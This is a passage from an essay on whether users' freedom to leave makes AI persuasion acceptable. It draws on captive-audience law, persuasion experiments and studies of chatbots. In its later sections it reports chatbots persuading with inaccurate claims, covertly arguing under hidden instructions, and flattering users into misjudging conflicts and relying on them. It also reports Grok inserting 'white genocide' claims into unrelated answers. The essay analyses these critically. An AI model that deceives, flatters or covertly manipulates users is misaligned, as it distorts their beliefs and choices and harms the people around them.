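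In discussing exploitation, Benn and Lazar compare technology companies to the collector of a priceless jigsaw puzzle whose pieces are scattered among millions of people, with many duplicates. The collector buys a full set cheaply and then spends a fortune putting it together. They prefer this analogy to one of an art collector who buys a masterpiece for next to nothing from an owner who doesn't know what it is, because one person's data really is worth next to nothing. No single seller of a puzzle piece has much of a grievance, but together the sellers have handed over something immensely valuable, on terms they would have refused if they could have bargained as a group.

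The argument about privacy is similar. Users and companies jointly produce most behavioural data, so Benn and Lazar doubt that a user has a natural right to sole control of it. They are much more worried that companies now have a reason to record everything, and that a few people can see the records. Uber's founder used to show off a "God View" that showed where everyone using the service was.

On manipulation, they argue that a targeted advert has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour, and usually little is at stake for that person. Across a whole population, though, these small chances add up to a predictable effect, which they call *stochastic manipulation*, and which lets a few people steer a great many. Even failed manipulation can do damage, because citizens who suspect that others have been manipulated stop taking their arguments seriously.

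The structural argument carries over to chatbots, but the reassurance about individuals may not, because it relied on evidence that online advertising barely works. Benn and Lazar also hold that manipulators wrong their victims more seriously when the attempt was more likely to succeed. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinion on basic income by 21 points. The covert version did far less. But if a company could move opinion by close to 21 points through deception, Benn and Lazar's reasoning implies that each person deceived would have a serious complaint of their own.

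Small influences also escape the usual safeguards. Orlando Lazar (2021) points out in *Micro-Domination* that republican theorists rely on people to complain about those who have power over them. Nobody complains when the choices seem trivial. A user is unlikely to appeal to a tribunal because an assistant suggested one brand of coffee over another, even if it makes the same suggestion to everybody.

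Benn and Lazar acknowledge that the remedy is difficult. Millions of people who can't coordinate need some authority to act for them, but the companies are already too powerful for the job, and governments with the same access to people's lives would be worse. Limiting unequal power by law requires creating another power, which must then be limited too.

### Is domination too cheap a complaint?

If merely being *able* to interfere with someone counts as dominating them, almost everybody dominates almost everybody. A strong neighbour could knock you down. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman observes that persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings. Keith Dowding, a political scientist, adds that some group could always gang up on you. A professor's students could together drive the professor out of the room. If domination is that common, it is hardly worth complaining that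 an AI company does it too. Philosophers call this the problem of *cheap domination*.

Blunt replies that domination comes in degrees and the aim is to reduce it. You can plan around a small risk of robbery, but a slave can't plan anything without the master's permission. That is true, but it doesn't show where a chatbot falls on this scale.

Lovett and others consider what the powerful could do without facing consequences. You can safely ignore a neighbour who would go to prison for hitting you. The professor can also ignore the students, because none of them has reason to think the rest would join in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the professor with a homeless person who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The homeless person knows that the diners and staff are ready to act together, even though the diners have made no agreement.

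A friend who lies to you risks losing the friendship and perhaps a fraud charge. A company whose chatbot slightly misleads a million people in separate conversations may risk nothing until somebody compares those conversations. With routine outside testing, the company would risk consequences much as the friend does.

Two other replies avoid the problem but have greater drawbacks. Christopher McCammon counts power as domination only if it can override what you want, whatever your reasons. The agency that can stop your pension has that power, but a chatbot that argues for basic income doesn't, since you can ignore it and close the window. However, manipulation doesn't override anyone's will, so this definition leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Victoria Costa objects that a woman who avoids her husband's interference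 by charming him would then not be dominated, which is the same mistake as in the case of the slave and the master's moods.

### Doctors and teachers

Unequal power is also often good. Patients want a doctor who knows far more than they do, and pupils learn from teachers they didn't choose and can't leave. A rule against such inequalities would eliminate most expert help, including help from AI.

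Republicans have faced this objection about parents, who have enormous power over their children. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a relationship can be valuable even if some parts of it aren't. The test is whether the relationship would be worse with less arbitrary power and everything else unchanged. Giving children legal rights didn't ruin family life. Likewise, patients benefit from a doctor's knowledge but not from the doctor's ability to hide mistakes. Medical records, licensing and second opinions make mistakes harder to hide without making the doctor less knowledgeable.

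An AI tutor is a harder case because the skill that makes it useful may also make it dangerous. A tutor that can get a bored 12-year-old to persist with fractions could probably also get them to want a particular brand of trainers. Making it less persuasive would make it a worse tutor, so the checks have to apply to how the company uses it. Schools could ban it from selling anything, and inspectors could read a sample of its lessons. Inspectors would also need to see changes before pupils do, because a company can alter the lessons of ten million children overnight, far more than a bad teacher could reach.

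## Captive audiences in law and in persuasion experiments

A class of 12-year-olds can't walk out when their AI tutor starts praising a brand of trainers. They are a *captive audience*, people who cannot avoid a message or can do so only by taking on a burden they should not have to bear. The exit standard implies that captivity makes an influence worse regardless of the message or who profits from it. American judges have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly in cases about adverts and protesters. Political scientists have tested the related question of whether a message still works on people who would rather have avoided it.

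### From streetcars to front doors

In the late 1940s, the company that ran Washington's streetcars and buses fitted them with loudspeakers and played passengers a local radio station. About 90 per cent of the output was music and the rest was announcements and adverts, as the US Supreme Court recorded in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952). Two passengers objected that they had no choice but to listen. They won in the appeals court, which noted in *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951) that the station had promised advertisers "a guaranteed audience".

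The Supreme Court ruled against the passengers, holding that people on public transport can't expect the privacy they have at home and must allow for the wishes of other riders. Most riders had said in a survey that they liked the radio or didn't mind it. Justice Felix Frankfurter stayed out of the case because, as a victim of the loudspeakers himself, he felt too strongly about them. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that streetcar riders are there "as a matter of necessity, not of choice" and that a government that could make them listen to music could later make them listen to propaganda.

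In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that let anyone who received an advert they found sexually provocative have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to them. No official checked whether the advert was provocative, so a householder could in principle have used the law against any advert. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to press unwanted material on people in their own homes.

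If the law considered only how hard it was to exit, these cases would have been decided the other way. The riders could escape the radio only by finding another way to work, whereas the householder could throw the letter away. The outcomes differ partly because the letters came to a home, but also because the riders were asking for silence in the whole streetcar, while the householder only wanted letters to stop coming to one address. A chatbot is more like the letterbox, because a company can turn off product recommendations for one user without affecting anybody else, so it has less excuse for making people put up with them.

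A year later, in *Cohen v. California*, the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had walked through a Los Angeles courthouse in a jacket with a profane slogan against the military draft. The Court said people who disliked the slogan could protect themselves "simply by averting their eyes". This form of exit takes very little effort, but people would know to use it only after reading the slogan.

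Looking away was also the issue in *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974). Harry Lehman, a candidate for state office in Ohio, wanted to advertise on a city's public transport. The city sold the space to businesses, including cigarette advertisers, but not to politicians, although riders were just as captive to the commercial adverts. The city won by five votes to four. Four of the justices in the majority treated it much like a firm deciding what to sell, and mentioned the captive audience as one of several reasonable concerns. Only Douglas, who supplied the fifth vote, rested his decision on the captive audience. The dissenters thought that riders could look away.

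The Court came closest to a real captive-audience rule in *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988). Anti-abortion protesters, sometimes more than 40, had repeatedly picketed a doctor's home in Brookfield, Wisconsin, and the town banned picketing aimed at a particular house. The Court upheld the ban because a family with a crowd outside its door cannot avoid the message. But the ban applied to every cause, and the protesters could still march through the neighbourhood, knock on doors and post leaflets.

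Since then the doctrine has hardly grown. In 2011, the Court refused to apply it for the father of a marine whose funeral a church had picketed from about 1,000 feet away, and said it had used the doctrine only sparingly. Bruenig (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* that a federal appeals court found judges have relied on captivity to support only two sorts of restriction: those that apply whatever the speaker is saying, such as limits on time and place, and those that cover the government's own property, such as the sides of its buses.

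All these cases are about when the government may silence a speaker, which is a narrower question than whether the speaker treats the audience fairly. The riders' defeat in *Pollak* doesn't show that the loudspeakers were fair to them. A benefits agency can keep politics out of its own chatbot without any captive-audience doctrine, by instructing the chatbot to stay neutral, but callers would have a harder time getting a court to require this.

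### Meetings that workers can't skip

American employers who want to keep a union out often hold meetings during paid working hours to tell staff why they should vote against it. For 76 years, employers could discipline anyone who didn't attend. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal law on unions, ended this in November 2024 in a case about Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island. The board explained in *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful* that compulsory meetings tend to coerce employees who are deciding whether to join a union.

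The decision still lets employers hold the same meetings and make the same arguments, as long as attendance is voluntary. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, they also may not record who attends, stays away or leaves. This matters because workers who are free to leave still have reason to stay if their manager writes down the names of those who go.

This is about as pure a use of the exit standard as the law offers, because the Board changed only whether people could leave. That leaves open whether captivity had made Amazon's arguments more effective. The company lost the 2022 Staten Island vote despite its compulsory meetings (Fortune, 2024), but one election can't show how many votes the meetings changed.

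The rule may not last. Crystal Carey, the agency's General Counsel, asked the Board to reverse it in a case about the delivery company UPS, and repeated the request in an August memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026). By custom, overturning a precedent takes three votes, and Teachout (2026), in *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*, reports that Republicans have held three of the four filled seats since August. The new majority reversed its first precedent in September, but that precedent concerned workers' outbursts. The law firm Jackson Lewis points out that existing precedents bind employers until the Board acts. By early December, the Board had apparently not acted on this one.

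Many states have their own bans, which usually cover politics and religion as well as unions. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association, which is suing to overturn Connecticut's ban, counts 12 such states in *Judge Blocks California ‘Captive Audience’ Law*. Minnesota's ban survived in February 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it (Minnesota Attorney General, *Supreme Court declines to take up challenge to Minnesota's ban*, 2026). Federal judges have also dismissed challenges in Connecticut and Illinois on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the bans violate employers' freedom of speech.

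The appeals court that covers California did reach that question at the end of October 2026 and kept the state's law on hold. California argued that the law restricts only punishment, since employers may say what they like to anyone who stays. The judges replied that whether an employer may punish an absence depends on what the meeting was about. Under the law, a worker may skip a talk on the governor but not one on forklifts. The law therefore regulates the content of speech and has to pass the strictest constitutional test, which the court thought it would probably fail.

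But the difference between a talk about the governor and a talk about forklifts is the one that matters morally, because the first is advocacy and the second is instruction. A state could avoid the constitutional problem by letting workers skip every meeting, but that would also let them skip fire drills.

Employers can argue that they pay for the time and that anyone who objects can quit. The first argument has some force, since people accept wages for sitting through many tedious things. But most people would say that a wage pays for work and the training it requires, not for an hour of attention to the owner's politics. Quitting is an exit, but it costs the worker their income.

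### Do people who want to leave change their minds?

It is hard to tell from ordinary life whether captive audiences are easier to persuade. People who watch a partisan news channel mostly chose it, so they already differed from everyone else before they started watching. Most experiments remove that choice by showing everyone the same clip, so researchers can't tell who would have changed the channel.

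De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, combined the two approaches. They first asked people which kind of media they would choose, with partisan news among the options. Then they let a random part of the sample choose freely and assigned media to the rest at random, regardless of stated preference. In the assigned group, some people who had asked for entertainment got partisan news and others got entertainment, so any later difference in their opinions measures how the news affects people who would have avoided it. The free group's choices show how closely people's stated preferences match what they pick.

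Partisan news could polarise both its regular audience and people who would normally have avoided it. News from the other side could also bring the two camps closer together. So people can still be influenced when they want to leave. But the results don't show that unwilling viewers are generally easier to persuade than willing ones, and other studies disagree about which group is easier to persuade.

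The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013) that partisan television had less effect on average when people could switch to entertainment. They argue that the viewers who switch are often those it would have persuaded most, because people bored by politics tend to have weaker opinions about it. On this account, captivity is dangerous because it keeps the most persuadable people watching.

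*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) suggests the reverse. In this field experiment during the 2024 US elections, researchers paid people to follow assigned creators. Those who found their creators more interesting and trustworthy changed their political views more, even though they didn't watch noticeably more of the videos. Participants rated the creators afterwards, so some may have warmed to them because they had come to agree with them. The pattern was similar, though less certain, when the researchers instead used ratings predicted from what they knew about people beforehand.

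These findings may be compatible, since people want to leave for different reasons. Someone who is bored by a message may have no settled view to defend, while someone who distrusts the speaker has already discounted what they hear. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied distrustful viewers in September 2020, when they paid 304 of 763 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. The viewers learned things that Fox had barely covered and changed some of their opinions, but most of the changes had faded two months later.

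Evidence about willing audiences therefore can't settle what would happen to captive ones. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) re-examines data from the years when Fox News was spreading across American cable networks. It concludes that the channel had a fairly large effect on the votes of people who watched because it had become available, and that the data say little about the population as a whole. A captive audience would include all those other people. (None of these experiments held anyone captive either. A participant who had had enough could stop and lose a small payment.)

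Even if captive listeners are harder to persuade, making them stay can greatly increase a message's total effect. Suppose 20 people in every 100 would choose to listen, and the message moves each of them by 5 points. If the other 80 leave, the average shift across all 100 is 1 point. If they have to stay and the message moves each of them by only 3 points, the average more than triples, to 3.4 points.

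### Four cases

Captivity and wrongness can come apart, and it helps to imagine each of these cases with the audience's freedom reversed.

| Case | Can the audience leave? | Is the influence acceptable? | What if it were the other way round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners must attend propaganda lectures | No | No | Less bad, since they could stay in their cells |
| A school teaches children to read | No | Yes | Worse, since some would give up before they could read |
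| A caller tricks someone out of their savings | Yes | No | Even worse, and close to robbery |
| Two candidates debate on television | Yes | Yes | Mildly objectionable, since everyone would have to watch |

The ability to exit doesn't by itself explain why the lectures are worse than the reading lessons, or why the fraud is worse than the debate. Still, in three of the four rows, removing it makes the influence worse, as the graded view predicts.

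In the Korean War, Chinese captors made American prisoners sit through political lectures, with little success. Only 21 refused to go home when the war ended. The lectures were still wrong, because the captors used their control over the prisoners' lives to get a hearing they could never have got otherwise. But a compulsory course on controlling one's temper seems defensible for a violent offender, at least if it is honest, has some prospect of helping, and lets the offender argue back.

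Reading lessons are the exception to the graded view. Like the civic education that Taylor recommends, they make it easier to leave other things later, such as a bad job or website. They also don't commit a child to any opinion. American law has stopped schools from requiring that kind of commitment, and since *West Virginia Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) they can't make pupils salute the flag. In *Captive Audience*, Shapiro suggests that the right not to profess what one doesn't believe could imply a right not to be made to listen to unwelcome messages. In schools, that right would need strict limits, because pupils could otherwise refuse ordinary lessons such as algebra.

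A defender of the exit standard won't count fraud victims as free to leave, because they don't know what they would be leaving. But that defense relies entirely on honesty, because the same person would be exactly as free to hang up on an honest salesperson who called about the same investment.

Exit isn't the whole reason debates are acceptable either. A party's own broadcast is just as easy to switch off, but no opponent answers back in it. Debates also seem to have little effect. The estimates in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) imply that watching one changes the share of people who vote as they had said they would by at most about 1 percentage point among the under-50s, and by less among older voters. But that isn't why debates are acceptable, since most people would think it good for democracy if a brilliant debate moved 20 per cent of the electorate.

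### When using an AI is compulsory

Employers have begun to require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. That August, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said he had fired engineers who hadn't started using AI coding tools within days of his order and had no good reason. These employees can't stop using the tools without risking their jobs. But a coding assistant mostly influences how they write code, which is the employer's business, just as the subject of the forklift talk is.

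It would be different if an employee asked the same assistant whether to join a union and the company had set it up to discourage them. The NLRB's 2024 decision is about meetings and may not cover a conversation the employee started. California's law protects workers who decline to receive "communications" as well as those who skip meetings, so it might have helped, but it remains on hold. Workplace software also tends to log who used it and what they typed, so an employer that must not record who walks out of a meeting about a union could still learn from its chatbot's logs who had asked about unions. A sensible rule would keep the employer's views on unions and politics out of any AI tool that staff have to use, and stop managers from reading the logs when employees ask about these subjects.

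Pupils will be captive on a larger scale. In December 2025, El Salvador's government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced a plan to bring the company's chatbot Grok to more than a million pupils in over 5,000 state schools within two years. Teaching fractions with a chatbot easily passes the reading test, but the chatbot might also bring up other subjects. In May 2025, Grok started inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on the social network X, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. People on X could dismiss the claims and close the app. A child whose teacher has set an exercise on Grok can do either much less confidently, so a school that makes a chatbot compulsory should hold it to the standard of a textbook and have a lesson ready that doesn't need it.

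Prisoners are literally captive, and AI has reached them mainly through monitoring. Securus, which provides phone services to American prisons, told *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025 that it had trained an AI model on years of recorded calls and was testing whether it could detect planned crimes. Someone who knows that software is analysing every call may say less to their spouse, even though the model is not used to persuade anyone. Prisoners hear a warning that the company records calls, but they can refuse only by no longer phoning home. Preventing crime may justify the monitoring. It is much less clear that it justifies using family conversations to build a commercial product, and prisoners can't accept the monitoring while refusing the commercial use.

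Claimants who ring Social Security can at least get away from its chatbot by asking for an agent, so what matters is how much they lose by doing so. The Board's conditions for a voluntary meeting apply quite well here. Social Security should tell callers at the start that they can have a person, and they should lose nothing by asking for one. If a caller spends ten minutes with the chatbot before asking for an agent, their place in the queue should date from when they rang, so that people who give the chatbot a fair try don't wait longest.

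## Whether leaving undoes AI persuasion

Someone talking to a chatbot at home can leave by closing the window, without asking for an agent or waiting in a queue. If the ability to leave were ever enough to make an influence acceptable, it should be enough here. But closing the window only stops further influence. How well that protects the user depends on how much of the earlier influence stays with them and whether people actually leave the conversations that are bad for them.

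### How chatbots change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points.

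Giving a model information about the user, which people often worry will make AI more persuasive, added less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence helped much more. The effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told it to be as persuasive as it could. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade best, and sent the user that one. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9.

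Fact-checking software, which mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, a conversation moved opinion by about 16 points and contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim. The inaccuracy may be only a by-product of these methods, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

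In newer experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues pitted AI against people, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

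The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can produce, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Nobody can check that many in 14 minutes, and participants could barely tell the true claims from the false. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims they heard and whether they thought their partner had lied. Their sense of having learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

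All these people could have left. In the 2025 experiments, they could stop after two exchanges and still collect a fixed fee, but they completed seven on average, presumably because they enjoyed the discussion. Their staying isn't evidence that they consented to being told false claims, because they didn't know which claims were false.

### After the window closes

The exit standard depends on how much persuasion lasts after people leave the conversation, which follow-up surveys measure. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments retained 36 to 42 per cent of the opinion change. In the newer experiments, most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

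Leaving helps because it gives most of the persuasion time to wear off. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of that effect survives each month. A month later, a person who left after one conversation is 4 points from where they started. If they instead have another conversation every month and the effects add up, they will eventually be almost 17 points from where they started after each conversation, falling to 6 or 7 before the next. Nobody has shown that the effects add up like this. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument had much less effect than a single open conversation, which suggests that they may not.

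When a persuasive effect fades, that also doesn't undo what people have already done. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI fundraiser raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional human fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity still had the first donation. Similarly, a voter persuaded by a chatbot just before an election can't take the vote back when the effect wears off.

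### When people like the influence

Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them, which researchers call *sycophancy* when it is excessive. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 cases from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong in these cases, but the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

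The researchers asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight exchanges, with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that they also rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

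The comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to plain honesty, because the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Fewer participants might have preferred the flattering chatbot if the other had been honest without automatically condemning them.

Even so, the study is a problem for anyone who takes staying as a sign of approval. The users did approve, but many seem to have been wrong about what they were getting. They described the flattering chatbot with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as users of the critical one did. Somebody who wants a friend to take their side after a bad day may be happy with flattery, and there is nothing wrong with that, but it is different if they think they are getting an impartial opinion. The other person in the conflict, who may never have used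 the chatbot, also misses out on an apology.

Flattery can make leaving an AI less attractive even when the company puts up no barrier. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. After three weeks, users of a flattering AI were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

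### What Claude's users gave a thumbs-up

Experiments like these can't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had Claude rate each conversation so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

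The ratings measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might agree with a user that their family is spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked seriously distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

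The study also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were much lower than average when there were signs that users had actually acted on Claude's advice against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it, but higher than average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false.

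This fits the assumption, used in the earlier arithmetic about unnoticed harm, that people react only to the losses they notice. Someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, but a person who now believes in a plot against them is grateful to the chatbot for uncovering it and has no reason to leave.

The study has limits. Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see who later stopped using Claude. Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale that still allows a lot of disagreement.

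A defender of exit could also point out that many of these users got what they asked for when Claude told them who was right or what to text back, and people are entitled to take advice. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't bad in itself, as when a patient defers to a doctor. But a user who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for the truth, and hasn't agreed to be told "you're not" regardless.

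### Judging influence by its means

If people stay for influences that mislead them, it may be better to judge an influence by how it works than by whether people can leave. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They also separate harm done by the *process* of persuasion from harm done by its *outcome*. An honest argument can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, somebody might persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal that, unknown to both of you, contains something the child is allergic to. Manipulation wrongs you even if it turns out well, so on this view a chatbot that lies to its user has wronged them as soon as it does so, even if they could close the window a minute later.

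El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. The political chatbots are also a mixed case. They offered facts and evidence, as a rational persuader should, but about a fifth of their claims were inaccurate, and they made claims faster than anyone could assess them.

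A longer list of objections may help with mixed cases. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) treat influence as acceptable unless something about it makes it wrong, and sort the possible wrongs under five headings. The ability to leave bears on all five, though it isn't a heading itself.

| SHAPE heading | The influence may be wrong if | What being able to leave does about it |
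|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People don't know that someone means to influence them, or how | Very little until they find out |
| Harm | It makes them or others worse off | Prevents further harm to users who notice it |
| Agency | It removes options, attaches costs to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist | Keeps one option open, but doesn't help people whose reason it has bypassed |
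| Privacy | It relies on surveillance or on data that people didn't expect anyone to use this way | Stops them supplying more data, but doesn't erase what the company has inferred |
| Exogeneity | It puts someone else's interests above theirs, or gives one group power over another | Gives the company a reason to serve them, if it would miss them |

*Exogeneity* means that the influence serves interests from outside the person. A recommendation system rigged to favour an election candidate is an example, even if it harms no individual voter.

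The exit standard fits most naturally under agency, because leaving is both an option and a way to resist. But a flattering chatbot that its users take for an impartial adviser raises concerns about secrecy, harm to their relationships, and agency, since SHAPE gives flattery as an example of a technique that is hard to resist. If its maker tolerates the flattery because it brings users back, the chatbot also raises a concern about exogeneity. The standard leaves out a lot, because all of these concerns remain even though users can leave whenever they like.

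But SHAPE lists possible objections without ranking them. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues accept that each can have exceptions. For instance, a robot that helps stroke patients recover might do more good by hiding how slowly they are progressing. A designer can use the list to identify objections, but someone still has to decide whether they are serious enough to stop.

### Influence that nobody intended

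Judging influence by its means seems to require someone who chose those means. That makes AI hard to judge this way, because a company may reward a chatbot for high ratings without anyone wanting it to flatter people. Graff (2025) makes this point about social media in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. In Graff's example, a user, Alice, scrolls through photos of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. The site's algorithm has learned that people like Alice click on adverts for concert tickets when they are in that mood, so it shows her one, and she buys two tickets.

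Most accounts of manipulation require an intention to manipulate, and Graff argues that it is hard to say who had one here. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own. Its employees may each have worked on a small part of the system without foreseeing the result. Few people would want to base a complaint on the claim that the algorithm had intentions.

Graff proposes treating such influence as a kind of negligence. It is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have avoided it, unless something outweighs that wrong. Autonomy here means being able to act for good reasons and make choices that fit one's wider plans. If Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, one concert wouldn't matter much, but a year of evenings chosen by an algorithm would. We can blame the company without proving that she lost her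 autonomy on any particular night, just as we can blame someone for exposing workers to asbestos without knowing which of them will fall ill.

In his case for exit, Robert Nozick forbids people to design others' wants only when they do so knowingly. Graff's standard fills this gap by also covering what a company *should* have known. After the studies of flattery, no AI company can claim that the effects of training on user ratings are unforeseeable.

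An easy exit might count as a precaution, but a landlord whose building is about to collapse can't excuse the danger by saying that the tenants were free to move out, unless they knew about it and had somewhere to go. If years of scrolling have damaged Alice's attention, as some research on heavy social media use suggests they can, leaving may also do little to help her resist the next app. Graff makes a stronger case that the risk exists than for how large it is, giving examples instead of measuring how much autonomy people lose.

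### What a defender of exit can reply

People leave human persuaders with changed minds too, and nobody thinks a friend who wins an argument should have to undo the effect. The experiments largely support comparing AI to human persuaders. A good debater moved opinion by about 8 points in one conversation, and an AI working at human speed did about as well as the best-prepared debaters. An AI working at full speed differs only in degree. An influence therefore isn't wrong just because it outlasts the conversation. But we can't conclude from this that being able to leave makes an influence acceptable, since a con artist's victim could have walked away at any point and still has every reason to complain. We accept the friend's influence mostly because friends tend to argue honestly.

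The defender may say that a lasting change of mind isn't wrong if true reasons caused it. Someone who supports basic income after learning a relevant fact is better informed, and it would be odd to want that change undone when they close the app. The evidence suggests that AI can persuade people this way, since most of the models' claims were accurate and lying didn't make them more persuasive. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that a model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when they told it to use only accurate information. Requiring accuracy therefore offers some protection, although a chatbot could still mislead people by giving them only the facts that favour one side.

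Persuasion can be defended on the ground that the reasons given were true. This is a good defence, but it doesn't depend on exit, since it would also justify changing the mind of someone who couldn't leave, such as a pupil in a science lesson. Users also can't check for themselves whether the defence applies, because they can't tell which of the reasons they heard were true.

A third possibility is that users can check what they heard with a rival source. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. The researchers arranged that conversation, though, whereas people at home have to arrange their own, and they are least likely to do so when they feel they have just learned a lot. On personal matters, another chatbot may not help much, since Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency to flatter across the leading models. A user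 who has fallen out with their sister could ask three chatbots and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The reply about rival sources is strongest when the service itself shows users a rival source. A chatbot that has argued for basic income could end by offering the best case against it, perhaps from another company's model. Users could still close the window, but they wouldn't have to become suspicious before hearing the other side.

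### Would the influencer be willing to say so?

A different test is whether whoever is influencing a person would be willing to tell them about it. Anthropic uses such a test in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Under it, Claude should treat discomfort about disclosing how it is influencing someone as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

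An AI system can pass either the disclosure test or the exit test and fail the other. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had hidden instructions to argue about basic income, so it fails the disclosure test, but it passes the exit test because its users could stop at any moment. A benefits phone line that told callers it was about to praise the government would pass the disclosure test and fail the exit test.

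The disclosure test works fairly well in some of the cases that are hardest for an exit standard. The online casino that offers free bets to likely addicts would not want to tell them, "We are offering you this because you seem to have a gambling problem and were about to leave." A company also would not want its chatbot to say that it agreed with a user because people come back to chatbots that agree with them. The test doesn't depend on users noticing anything, and designers can apply it before a product has any users.

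But the test relies on the judgement of the party with something to gain. An outsider can check whether users can delete an account, but not whether a company would be willing to reveal something. A shameless company could pass easily, and might even boast to advertisers that its system picks the most persuasive of a dozen replies. A chatbot that has learned to flatter people may not recognise that it is doing so, and would then have nothing to feel uncomfortable about. Graff's idea of negligence covers that case better, because it doesn't depend on what the influencer knows about itself.

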